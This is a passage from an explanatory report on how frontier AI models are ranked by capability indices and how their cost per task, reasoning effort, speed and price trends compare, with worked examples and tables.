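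The old tie was probably wrong, and on balance the firm was right to replace a test that was no longer useful. It would have avoided most of the suspicion if it had revised the index on a schedule fixed in advance and published old and new scores side by side for a few months.

The episode also indicates how uncertain these scores are. For version 4.2, the firm ran the same tests repeatedly and estimated a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1%. That interval accounts for random variation between runs but not for the choice of tests, which made a difference of several points in this case.

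### How much of the difference one number captures

A single score is reasonable if models that do well on one test also do well on others, and mostly they do. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two tests rank the models in exactly the same order. The median was 0.79 for tests of the same kind of work and 0.68 for tests of different kinds.

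To measure the overall pattern, researchers use principal component analysis or a close relative, factor analysis. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much as possible of what remains, and so on. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component accounts for

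(1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

of the variation. Five unrelated tests would give 20%, and five tests that correlate at 0.875 would give 90%.

Published estimates of this share vary a lot. The highest comes from Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which also cites a larger study by Ilić and Gignac. The lowest comes from *CogBattery* (2026), which used cognitive tests that people have also taken. Three other analyses fall in between: *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

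| Study | Data | Variation explained by the first factor | Further factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 tests | 90% | None; the second component explains 7% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 tests | 75% | None |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | Results pooled from many benchmarks | Almost 70% | Up to two |
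| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 66% | One, for reading, writing and specialist knowledge |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks behind the ECI, from 2023 on | About 50% | One, borderline |
| *CogBattery* | Cognitive tests | 39% | One |

Most of these studies compare their results with those from a table of random numbers of the same size, and count a factor as real only if it explains more than chance would.

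The choice of tests explains some of the spread. Krakauer's five tests cover academic knowledge, mathematics, code and science, while Epoch's set also includes using a computer, playing games and understanding video. Even within one study, *CogBattery* found two dimensions in its full set of measures and only one in a smaller set of 12 key results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an older analysis of 29 models that found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension correlated with the other two at 0.43 and 0.51, so this is compatible with a general ability behind all three.

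The choice of models matters at least as much. Models released years apart differ on almost any task, as Epoch AI warns, so a sample that covers a long period will make all the tests look closely related. Suppose that models' general ability has a standard deviation of 20 points over several years, and that each model's particular strengths and weaknesses add a standard deviation of 5 on any one test. General ability then accounts for 20² ÷ (20² + 5²), or 94%, of the variance in true ability on that test. Among the current leading models alone, the standard deviation of general ability might be only 3 points. If their particular strengths and weaknesses still add 5, general ability accounts for 3² ÷ (3² + 5²), or 26%, of the variance.

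So each test can have a different leader even when there is a strong general factor. A single combined score is reliable enough for ranking GPT-6 Astra above GPT-4, but it is much less useful for choosing between Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 for a particular job.

Krakauer's results by period are consistent with this, but the evidence is weak. On four tests, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It fell to 80% among seven models from the middle of 2024, and to 64% among four models released after that, when developers began to sell models that reason before answering. With only four models, the first component must explain at least a third of the variation even if the tests have nothing in common, and chance will usually make that share larger. Krakauer accepts that the data can't confirm a second factor.

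A stronger argument for a single number is its predictive power. Ho and colleagues compared their ability estimates with METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete. The estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with typically 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data. Some of this agreement arises because both measures rise from year to year, but so do scores on individual benchmarks. Ho and colleagues' formula also accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

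### The second dimension

Epoch AI's analysis found a pattern in the part of the scores that general ability doesn't explain. This second component gave positive weights to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights to tests of image and video understanding and the hardest mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Its size was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI had to fill in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have affected the result.

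Models with the same combined score can also differ widely on a single test. In data that Epoch AI published for models up to 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 without extended reasoning and OpenAI's o3-mini at medium effort both had an ECI of 138.6, but Opus 4.1 scored 40% on the OTIS mathematics problems and o3-mini scored 64%. By contrast, Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on software repair than its general ability predicted.

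The Epoch post offers two explanations for why scores mostly rise together. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Both would produce much the same table of scores. If the deep explanation is right, a model with a high index should also do well on a task that nobody has trained for, but if the contingent one is right, there is no particular reason to expect this.

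The second dimension is some evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on coding and tool use, and its models didn't become equally good at mathematics as a side effect. Epoch considers this weak evidence and puts more weight on the money that developers spend on specialized training tasks. Claude Opus 5's huge lead on one set of puzzles disappeared on a similar private set, which also supports the contingent explanation. The most likely answer is a mixture, because pretraining on general text seems to improve many abilities together, while later training adds strengths that don't transfer as well.

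Someone can accept that the scores reflect a single ability and still object to the units used to measure it. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a step from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) replies in *General capability* that, as with IQ, the size of the steps comes from the assumptions of the statistical model. Replacing σ with a different curve could stretch one part of the scale and compress another while fitting the scores about as well. The order of the models would mostly stay the same, but a claim that progress has doubled in speed would be less secure because it depends on the steps being equal.

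A ranking also depends on which kinds of work it counts. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields where they expect the most capable models to be worth their price, such as chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it did badly at software engineering, whereas Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first that month. Choosing fields by where they think AI will matter most is reasonable, but it makes the ranking depend on a forecast that other people may not share.

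### Separate indices for separate fields

Epoch AI has responded by publishing versions of the ECI for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside the general one. The mathematics and software versions use subsets of the benchmarks in the general index, while the cybersecurity version also includes benchmarks from outside it. To avoid very noisy results, Epoch AI requires a model to have scored between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the field.

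All the versions share one scale, so their scores are easy to compare. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 is as good at mathematics as one would expect of a model with a general score of 160. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra's mathematics score was four points above its general score, and its software engineering score was two points below it. Claude Fable 5.1's software engineering score was three points above its general score.

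These differences can change which model leads, but they are not very large. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a model with a three-point advantage should score about 57% where its rival scores 50%. The same advantage would produce a bigger gap on a steeper benchmark. The domain scores are probably less certain than the general score because they come from fewer tests, but they are still the better guide for somebody who knows what kind of work the model will do.

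### Leading an index and doing a job

The indexes described so far rank models against one another, but none shows whether the best model is good enough for a particular job. In October 2026 Epoch tested whether models were good enough for its own work. According to Mantell and Stewart, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch AI's staff do these tasks regularly, and that the models had to find the relevant background and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch graded the results by hand, to the standard it expects from its own staff. Grading by hand is slower and more expensive than an automatic test, but it lets Epoch include work that has no single right answer.

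Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65% on the grading criteria. They handled well-defined tasks reliably but failed on the more open-ended parts. This was a clear improvement over February, when Epoch's Anson Ho tried to automate his own job and the AI failed every task.

On November 17, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which then ranked first and second among public models on the ECI, Epoch's own capability index.

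The test is small, and one research group's standards may be stricter or looser than other employers'. An average of 65% also doesn't mean 65% of the work was usable, since a chart with one serious error may have to be redone. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why models look better on benchmarks. Benchmark designers often aim to separate new models from old ones rather than compare models with people, and they prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models for the tests.

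## What a result costs: price, tokens, effort and speed

A benchmark score doesn't show how much money or time it took to achieve. Some models use several times as many tokens as others to do the same work, so the price per million tokens that providers publish can be a poor guide to cost, though buyers often compare models by it.

### From token prices to cost per task

In its simplest form, the bill for one task is

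cost per task = (new input tokens × input price) + (cached input tokens × cached price) + (output tokens × output price).

Output tokens include the model's reasoning. Cached input, which is text the provider has already processed and kept in memory, costs much less. For GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis lists $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with a 90% discount for reading from the cache and a 25% surcharge for writing to it. OpenAI introduced the surcharge with GPT-5.6. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) explains that the surcharge exists because stored text takes up memory whether or not anyone uses it again.

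In this invented example, every kind of token costs 2.5 times as much from model P as from model Q, but P does the task for 29% less.

| | Model P: tokens | Model P: cost | Model Q: tokens | Model Q: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input ($10 or $4 per million) | 40,000 | $0.40 | 80,000 | $0.32 |
| Cached input ($1 or $0.40 per million) | 300,000 | $0.30 | 900,000 | $0.36 |
| Output ($50 or $20 per million) | 10,000 | $0.50 | 50,000 | $1.00 |
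| Total | | $1.20 | | $1.68 |

Cached input matters so much because an agent's harness usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, a 50-turn task ends with a conversation of 50,000 tokens, but the model has processed 1.275 million input tokens in total. Astra's run through the current Intelligence Index used 1.68 billion input tokens and 54 million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis. At list prices, the output would cost about $2,700. The input would cost $16,800 without caching, or about $1,700 if all of it were read from the cache.

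Artificial Analysis estimates costs using each model's typical cache rate in live service rather than the rate during the test. A customer whose software makes poor use of the cache could therefore pay several times the published figure.

The firm also has to average costs over very different tasks. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced cost per task in June, it divided the total bill by the number of tasks. It now averages the cost within each test and weights that average by the test's share of the index. The current index involves about 6,250 attempts per model. Nearly half of them are short factual questions, which carry 15% of the weight, and the 91 long office projects of AA-Briefcase carry another 15%. Without the weights, the average would mostly reflect the cost of the short factual questions.

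For quick comparisons, the firm also publishes a "blended" price, which assumes seven cached tokens and two new input tokens for every output token (Artificial Analysis). Astra's blended price is $7.70 per million tokens at every level of reasoning effort, but its cost per task ranges from $1.42 to $6.24. These figures don't apply directly to people who use Astra through a ChatGPT subscription, because they pay nothing extra per task until they use up their allowance.

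### GPT-6 Astra against its rivals

At its release, Astra cost exactly 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol for every kind of token, so it is a good test of list prices. The two bills would match if Astra's token use, weighted by price, were 40% of Sol's.

On September 9, Artificial Analysis reported that Astra cost $7.09 per coding task at maximum effort, about 15% more than Sol. Astra scored seven points higher and used a third as many tokens. At the two models' token prices, cutting every kind of token to a third would have made Astra 17% cheaper than Sol, so some kinds must have fallen by less. The 15% premium implies that Astra's token use, weighted by price, was 46% of Sol's.

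On the general index, Astra saved fewer tokens and cost about 60% more than Sol, which implies that its weighted token use was 64% of Sol's. The firm's first results, from September 3, had also shown no cost saving on that index. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that in those results Astra used fewer tokens than Sol, but its higher prices outweighed this. It also reports that Astra matched Claude Fable 5 on coding at less than half the cost.

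On September 3, Astra and Sol both scored 61 on the general index, so a buyer who relied on it would have paid more for no gain in score. By September 9, the firm had revised the index, and the model that cost about $1.20 more per task scored six points higher.

Comparing Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 is simpler because, as Willison notes, both have list prices of $10 and $50. The two models tied on September 9, but Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. Astra wrote 27,000 output tokens per task, compared with 78,000 for Fable 5.1. At $50 per million, those tokens cost $1.35 and $3.90, which explains 58% of the gap in cost per task. Much of the rest probably comes from sending longer conversations back to the model more often, since Fable 5.1 took more than twice as many turns as Astra on a test of professional tasks.

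A model that uses many tokens can still be good value, though, if its tokens are cheap enough. On September 4, Astra was on or near most of the frontier for score against output tokens, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese company Z.AI all had models on the frontier for score against cost (Artificial Analysis).

Costs from different versions of an index aren't comparable either. In July, Sol cost $1.04 per task at maximum effort. The September figures imply a cost of about $2.04, even though OpenAI had cut its token prices by then. Astra's cost rose from $3.26 in September to $6.24 in the current version of the index, at unchanged prices. Both costs probably rose because the newer tests require more tokens.

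The harness also affects the cost. Willison reports that Astra scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles for $19,000 with OpenAI's harness, which lets the model reuse earlier reasoning, and 62.7% for $26,000 with the default harness.

### How reasoning effort turns one model into a curve

A customer can also change the cost of a model by changing its reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis publishes results for Astra at different effort levels on the current index.

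| Effort | Score | Minutes per task | Seconds before the answer starts | Output tokens for the whole index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3.1 | 3 | 10.3 million |
| Medium | 52 | 6.6 | 6 | 18.2 million |
| High | 55 | 8.0 | 37 | 25.6 million |
| Xhigh | 55 | 9.4 | 97 | 32.3 million |
| Max | 57 | 19.2 | 200 | 54.3 million |

Moving from low to medium effort adds nine points and three and a half minutes, while moving from xhigh to max adds two points and almost ten minutes. High effort also looks better than xhigh, because it reaches the same rounded score in less time and with fewer tokens.

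How much extra reasoning raises scores evidently depends on the tests. On the September version of the index, going from low to max effort quadrupled Astra's cost but raised its score only from 46 to 53 (Artificial Analysis). On the current version, a similar increase in cost adds 14 points.

On some tests, extra effort does not improve the score. Kaliaperumal cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 on Frontier-Bench, a software test, where the model scored 44.4% at xhigh effort and 43.3% at max. A difference that small could be chance, but a customer would still have paid more for max effort without any visible gain.

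These curves show why OpenAI's middle model, Terra, did so badly in the comparison of the fifteen GPT-5.6 settings. In July, the three models looked like a sensible range at maximum effort.

| Model | Input and output price per million tokens | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | $1 and $6 | 51 | $0.21 |
| Terra | $2.50 and $15 | 55 | $0.55 |
| Sol | $5 and $30 | 59 | $1.04 |

No row dominates another. But Sol at lower effort and Luna at higher effort also fall within Terra's range, and Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) reported that one or the other dominated every Terra setting. Kaliaperumal later confirmed this. A buyer who wanted something between the best and the cheapest could turn down Sol's effort or turn up Luna's instead of using Terra.

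List prices were a good guide to cost per task within this family. Terra's tokens cost half as much as Sol's, and Luna's cost a fifth as much. At maximum effort, Terra's cost per task was 53% of Sol's, and Luna's was 20%. The three models must have used similar numbers of tokens per task, which models from different companies often don't.

Terra's failure also depended on prices at the time. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut Terra's price by 20% and Luna's by 80% on July 30. At the new price, Terra at maximum effort would have cost about 44 cents on the same tests, possibly less than the Sol setting that had beaten it.

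A model on the cost frontier can also have a specific weakness. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* reports that Luna beat Claude Fable 5 on the professional tasks of Agents' Last Exam at an estimated cost nearly 99% lower. But Kaliaperumal reports that Luna scored 41.3% on a test of finding details in very long texts, while Sol scored 91.5%. Luna would be a poor choice for a law firm with thousand-page files, even at its low cost per task.

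### Why faster tokens cost more

A provider can also sell the same model at different speeds. In *Inference Economics of Language Models*, Erdil (2025) calculates what this costs from the properties of the chips.

To produce one token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory and do about two arithmetic operations with each of them. Once it has read the parameters, it can use them for many customers at once. The group of requests that it handles together is called a batch. For a small model on a single chip,

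time per token = the larger of (size of the parameters ÷ memory speed) and (2 × number of parameters × batch size ÷ arithmetic speed)

chip time per token = time per token ÷ batch size.

Nvidia's H100 chip reads 3.3 trillion bytes a second, so a model with 8 billion parameters of two bytes each takes about 4.8 milliseconds to read. Each customer gets one token per pass through the parameters, or roughly 200 tokens a second. If the chip rents for $2 an hour and serves one customer, a million tokens cost about $2.70. If it serves 300 customers at once, a million tokens cost less than one cent, and each customer's text arrives just as fast, because the arithmetic still takes no longer than the reading. Beyond about 300 customers, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, so everyone's text slows down and the cost per token stops falling.

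There is hardly any trade-off between speed and cost on one chip, but there is one when the provider spreads a large model over many chips. Each chip reads a smaller share of the parameters, which is faster, but the chips have to exchange results several times in every layer, and the amount of data grows with the batch. To go faster, the provider has to shrink the batch, which leaves fewer customers to share the cost of the chips. Past a certain number of chips, the exchanges add more time than the faster reading saves, and extra chips make the model slower.

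Erdil estimates the size of this effect for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The fastest arrangement uses 48 chips to serve one customer at a time and generates 122 tokens a second. A cheaper one uses eight chips to serve 58 customers at once and generates 61 tokens a second, at $1.31 per million tokens. These speeds are for older models and chips, but the same constraints apply to newer ones.

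Some techniques improve speed without this sacrifice. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps or replaces each token so that the output follows the same probabilities as if it had written everything itself. Erdil estimates that this roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at a given cost per token.

To predict which speed providers will offer, Erdil assumes that customers choose the one that maximizes

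(tokens per second)^α ÷ price per token

and finds that an α of about 3 fits the market data. Under that formula, twice the speed is worth eight times the price. OpenAI sells a fast mode for Astra that is up to twice as fast at twice the price, so nearly everyone should want it. A single value of α is probably too simple. A programmer waiting at a screen will pay for speed, but a company that runs a job overnight has no reason to.

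For Astra at maximum effort, fast mode would at best cut the time for a task on the current index from 19.2 minutes to 9.6 and raise its cost from $6.24 to $12.48. The customer would pay 65 cents for each minute saved, or $39 an hour, which is worth paying if the task keeps someone who earns more than that waiting.

### Tokens per second and minutes per task

A model that writes quickly can still take a long time to finish. Artificial Analysis calculates

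time per task = output tokens per task ÷ output tokens per second.

In June, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 13.5 minutes per task, more than twice as long as the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, because it wrote more tokens (Artificial Analysis). Service speed also varies from week to week. Artificial Analysis has published two task times for Astra at maximum effort on the current index, 19.2 and 23.3 minutes. Both work out to about 52,000 tokens per task, at 45 and 37 tokens a second respectively, so only the speed of OpenAI's service differed.

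Real jobs take longer than these figures suggest. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the measured speed excludes the time tools take to run between the model's turns. If an agent waits ten minutes for a program to compile, that time isn't counted.

OpenAI estimates that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scores 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task and Sol scores 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Astra is better on both measures, but the times come from OpenAI's own simulations, and the company doesn't give a cost per task for this test. If Astra cost more, as it did on the general index, both models belong on a Pareto frontier that includes cost. But if the person waiting for the result has time worth $60 an hour, saving 35 minutes is worth $35, and few buyers would choose Sol to save a few dollars in tokens.

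### Merging score and cost into one number

With several settings on the frontier, a buyer needs some way to choose. Erol and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure called cost-of-pass, the expected spending per correct answer:

cost-of-pass = cost per attempt ÷ success rate.

A model that charges $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, so its cost-of-pass is $2. Zellinger and Thomson, whose method also counts the price of mistakes, object that this is true only if each attempt is independent. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each question, while another always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. Both have a success rate of 50%, but a customer could pay the second model to retry its failures forever without getting a correct answer.

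The September coding results show how the two methods work on real models. The table treats each index score as the share of tasks solved. Artificial Analysis gave Astra's cost in dollars but gave the other three only as rounded percentages above or below it, so those three costs are approximate.

| Model | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Cost-of-pass | Total if a failure costs $1 | Total if a failure costs $10 | Total if a failure costs $100 |
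|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | $6.20 | $11.27 | $6.65 | $10.70 | $51.20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62% | $7.09 | $11.44 | $7.47 | $10.89 | $45.09 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | $10.10 | $16.83 | $10.50 | $14.10 | $50.10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62% | $11.80 | $19.03 | $12.18 | $15.60 | $49.80 |

Sol is the best buy when a failure costs $1 or $10, and Astra is the best buy when it costs $100. The best choice changes from Sol to Astra at about $13, though rounding could move that figure by a few dollars. Astra dominates both Claude models on these numbers, but Fable 5.1 would still be a better choice than Sol when a failure costs $100.

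Sol has the lowest cost-of-pass, at $11.27, by a narrow margin. The model with the lowest cost-of-pass always wins under the price-of-error method too if each failure is priced at that amount. If that amount is v, each model costs at least v times its success rate. Adding the expected cost of failures, v times the failure rate, brings the total to at least v, and only the winner's total is exactly v.

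That price of error is reasonable when a failure only means trying again and wrong answers can be spotted for free. If every attempt needs checking, the buyer should add the cost of the check to the cost of the attempt before dividing by the success rate. With a $10 programmer review per attempt, a correct result costs $29.45 from Sol and $27.56 from Astra, so Astra becomes the better choice. Most code needs some review, which makes the cheaper model less attractive than plain cost-of-pass suggests.

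Zellinger and Thomson also put a price on delay:

expected total = cost per task + (price of delay × time taken) + (price of error × failure rate).

They add a similar term for questions a model declines to answer, so a buyer can treat a refusal as less harmful than a wrong answer.

Delay can cost more than tokens. On the current index, Astra at maximum effort costs $4.82 more per task than at low effort, takes about 16 minutes longer and scores 14 points higher. If each point means one more success per hundred tasks and nobody is waiting, maximum effort is worth paying for when a failure costs more than about $34. If waiting costs $1 a minute, that threshold rises to about $149. Treating points as success rates is a rough approximation, because part of the index compares models' work instead of grading it pass or fail.

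The price of an error is usually the hardest number to estimate. For a wrong medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson start from a malpractice payment of about $500,000. They put the chance that any given diagnosis leads to a lawsuit at 1 in 100,000, assume that two thirds of lawsuits involve a real error, and assume that 1 diagnosis in 100 is wrong. The price of an error is then

$500,000 × (2/3 × 1/100,000) ÷ (1/100) = $333.

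On those figures, only about one wrong diagnosis in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit over a real error, so the estimate covers the hospital's legal bills and almost none of the harm to patients. Counting that harm would put a far higher price on each wrong diagnosis and strengthen the case for the most accurate model.

The paper's thresholds are less certain for errors that cost little. The one-cent threshold for reasoning models is given as 20 cents elsewhere in the paper, though both figures are far below the cost of most mistakes at work.

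A buyer can also combine models in a cascade, which tries a cheap model first and calls a stronger one only when the cheap model's confidence seems low. Zellinger and Thomson tested three cascades that ended in the same strong model. When they assigned no cost to waiting time, using the strong model alone was generally better once an error cost more than 10 cents.

The exception was a cascade that began with Llama 3.1 405B, which did worse on its own than a smaller Llama model but was better at detecting its own errors. Its cascade beat the strong model in most scenarios, even with errors priced at up to $10,000. Llama 3.1 405B also graded the answers in the experiment, which may have inflated its results, although Zellinger and Thomson think the effect was small. If the result holds, a cheap model's value in a cascade depends heavily on how well it detects its own errors, which neither its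 score nor its cost per task measures.

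## Why a given ability gets cheaper while the best ability gets dearer

The cost of reaching a given score falls quickly, while the cost of setting a new record has often risen. OpenAI's releases between July and September 2026 show both trends. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) gives costs for four models on the same version of the Intelligence Index.

| Model | Released | Score | Cost per task |
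|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 47 | $1.99 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | 53 | $3.26 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 22 | 48 | $1.05 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 29 | 52 | $0.72 |

Astra raised OpenAI's best score by six points and cost 64% more per task than GPT-5.6 Sol. Less than four weeks later, GPT-6.1 Sol came within one point of Astra at 22% of its cost. A customer who always used OpenAI's top model paid more in September than in July, while one who needed a score of only about 50 could pay much less.

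### How fast a fixed score gets cheaper

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, measures how the price of a given ability falls. It tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates over three years, using five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. The price of a score drops whenever a new model reaches it for less or a provider cuts its prices.

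The cost of a given ability fell by an average of 47% a quarter, which leaves about 8% of the original cost after a year (0.53⁴), a 13-fold fall. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on the games and 16- to 19-fold on the mathematics tests. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) dates the 13-fold pace to 2023, and coarser evidence suggests that it goes back to late 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3.

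The main example in Roodman and Bye's article is the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, the first of OpenAI's o3 models could do this for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for four hundredths of a cent. The price fell 725-fold, or about 80-fold a year, which is six times the average rate.

Part of the difference comes from timing. The cost of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year soon after a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If the fall slows steadily between those two rates, a score becomes roughly 100 to 140 times cheaper in its first 18 months. That leaves a factor of at least five unexplained.

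A price cut probably accounts for most of it. The 18 months end in late July 2026, just when OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%. At Luna's original price of $6 per million output tokens, four hundredths of a cent would have bought only 67 tokens, even if reading the question were free. An example that starts with a new ability and ends with a large price cut will show a much faster fall than average.

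Prices per token have fallen far more slowly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, fitted a regression to the list prices of hundreds of models:

log(price per token) = constant + β × ability + effect of the month.

The month effect measures how the price of a given level of ability changes over time. Between January 2025 and July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), though it didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026. Almost all of the decline came from new models that offered more ability at similar prices. The prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year.

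The two results don't contradict each other. Zhu's index covers the whole market, whereas Epoch AI's result tracks the cheapest option, and a price per token doesn't reflect savings from using fewer tokens. When Zhu tracked only the cheapest of the more capable models, the price per token fell 2.3-fold a year, still far short of 13-fold. Zhu also tried to measure the cost per completed task and couldn't establish a decline, but the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, too few to test Epoch AI's figure.

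Zhu's other result is a bigger problem for Epoch AI. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor Zhu's ability scale showed signs that test questions may have leaked into training data. Dropping those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but in one version of the analysis it reduced the estimated yearly price fall from 53% to 30%. Leaks could also inflate the 13-fold figure, because a cheap new model trained on the questions can match an older model's score without matching its ability.

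### The rising cost of the record

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) studied both trends with one dataset in *The Price of Progress*. They collected token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' website, using the cheapest provider for each model. They multiplied those prices by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests. This gave them costs for three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, the OTIS Mock AIME mathematics test, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair. They had 138 costs for GPQA Diamond but only 21 for SWE-bench Verified.

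Their regression for the first trend is

log(cost of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time in years,

where logit(score) is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ shows how the cost of a fixed score changes in a year. With natural logarithms, a β₂ of −1.67 means a 5.3-fold fall.

That result for GPQA Diamond includes only models on the Pareto frontier for score and cost. The fall was 11.7-fold for the mathematics test and 4.7-fold for SWE-bench Verified, though the last estimate rests on 13 data points and is compatible with rising costs. Gundlach and colleagues summarize the fall as 5- to 10-fold a year, somewhat slower than Epoch AI's later estimate. They also found that the fall was faster at high scores, at 31-fold a year in the top band of GPQA Diamond scores compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest.

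The second trend is based only on models that set a new record. The cost of running them rose 3- to 18-fold a year across the three benchmarks. These rates are rough because each benchmark had only five to seven such models.

The two trends are compatible because a better score can require much more inference, meaning the computing used to run a trained model. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which inference becomes 10 times cheaper but one more percentage point takes 100 times as much of it. The cost of the record then changes by

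growth in inference ÷ fall in its price = 100 ÷ 10 = 10,

so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one, while the old score costs a tenth of what it did. On the same tenfold price fall, the measured rises of 3- to 18-fold would require 30 to 180 times as much inference each year.

Some of the measured progress came from spending more. Among Pareto-frontier models on GPQA Diamond, a year's gain would take a model from 50% to 79%, but only to 66% at constant cost. The effect of cost was smaller on the other two tests. On GPQA Diamond, it disappeared when Gundlach and colleagues looked only at the seven models that set records, probably because seven are too few to separate the effect of time from the effect of spending.

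Frequent changes to the tests make it hard to tell whether the rise continued in 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* put Astra's cost in September at $1.67 per task on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, about a quarter of the $6.24 it costs on the current version. A plot of the top models' costs that ignored the version would show a steep rise caused mostly by harder tests.

Comparisons within a single version of the index don't show a clear rise in the cost of the best ability. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol came within one point of the leader, Claude Fable 5, at about a third of the cost (Artificial Analysis). In September, GPT-6 Astra tied Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points more than GPT-6 Astra, with token prices 20% lower and cached input 60% cheaper (Artificial Analysis). If it used no more tokens than GPT-6 Astra, it cost $5 or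 less per task, compared with $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra.

So at least some record or near-record scores got cheaper in 2026. These cases aren't conclusive, though, because they all compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's more expensive ones or with other OpenAI models. A proper test would be to run Claude Fable 5.2, which held the record in November, and each earlier record-holder on the same tasks.

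### What makes the same score cheaper

Four things could explain why the cost of reaching a given score falls. Chips get cheaper per unit of computation, and better algorithms need less computation for the same result. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one's answers, which is called distillation. Providers can also accept thinner profit margins.

Gundlach and colleagues separate some of these causes by comparing open-weight models with the rest. Any company can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. If so, the falling price of open-weight models mostly reflects technology, and any faster fall among other models reflects shrinking margins. The researchers then divide out hardware improvement, which they assume cuts costs by 30% a year, a factor of 1.43. The table applies this method to their estimates, treating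 the gap between all models and open-weight ones as the effect of shrinking margins.

| Yearly fall in cost | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Better algorithms, including distillation | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Thinner margins | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| All three multiplied together | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

The two tests give similar estimates of about threefold for algorithms, but these depend on using only Pareto-frontier models. With every open-weight model included, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell just 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware alone should have achieved. The margin estimate is weaker still because it assumes that closed developers' algorithms improve no faster than open-weight developers' do. Any secret technique that cut their costs would appear in the table as a thinner margin.

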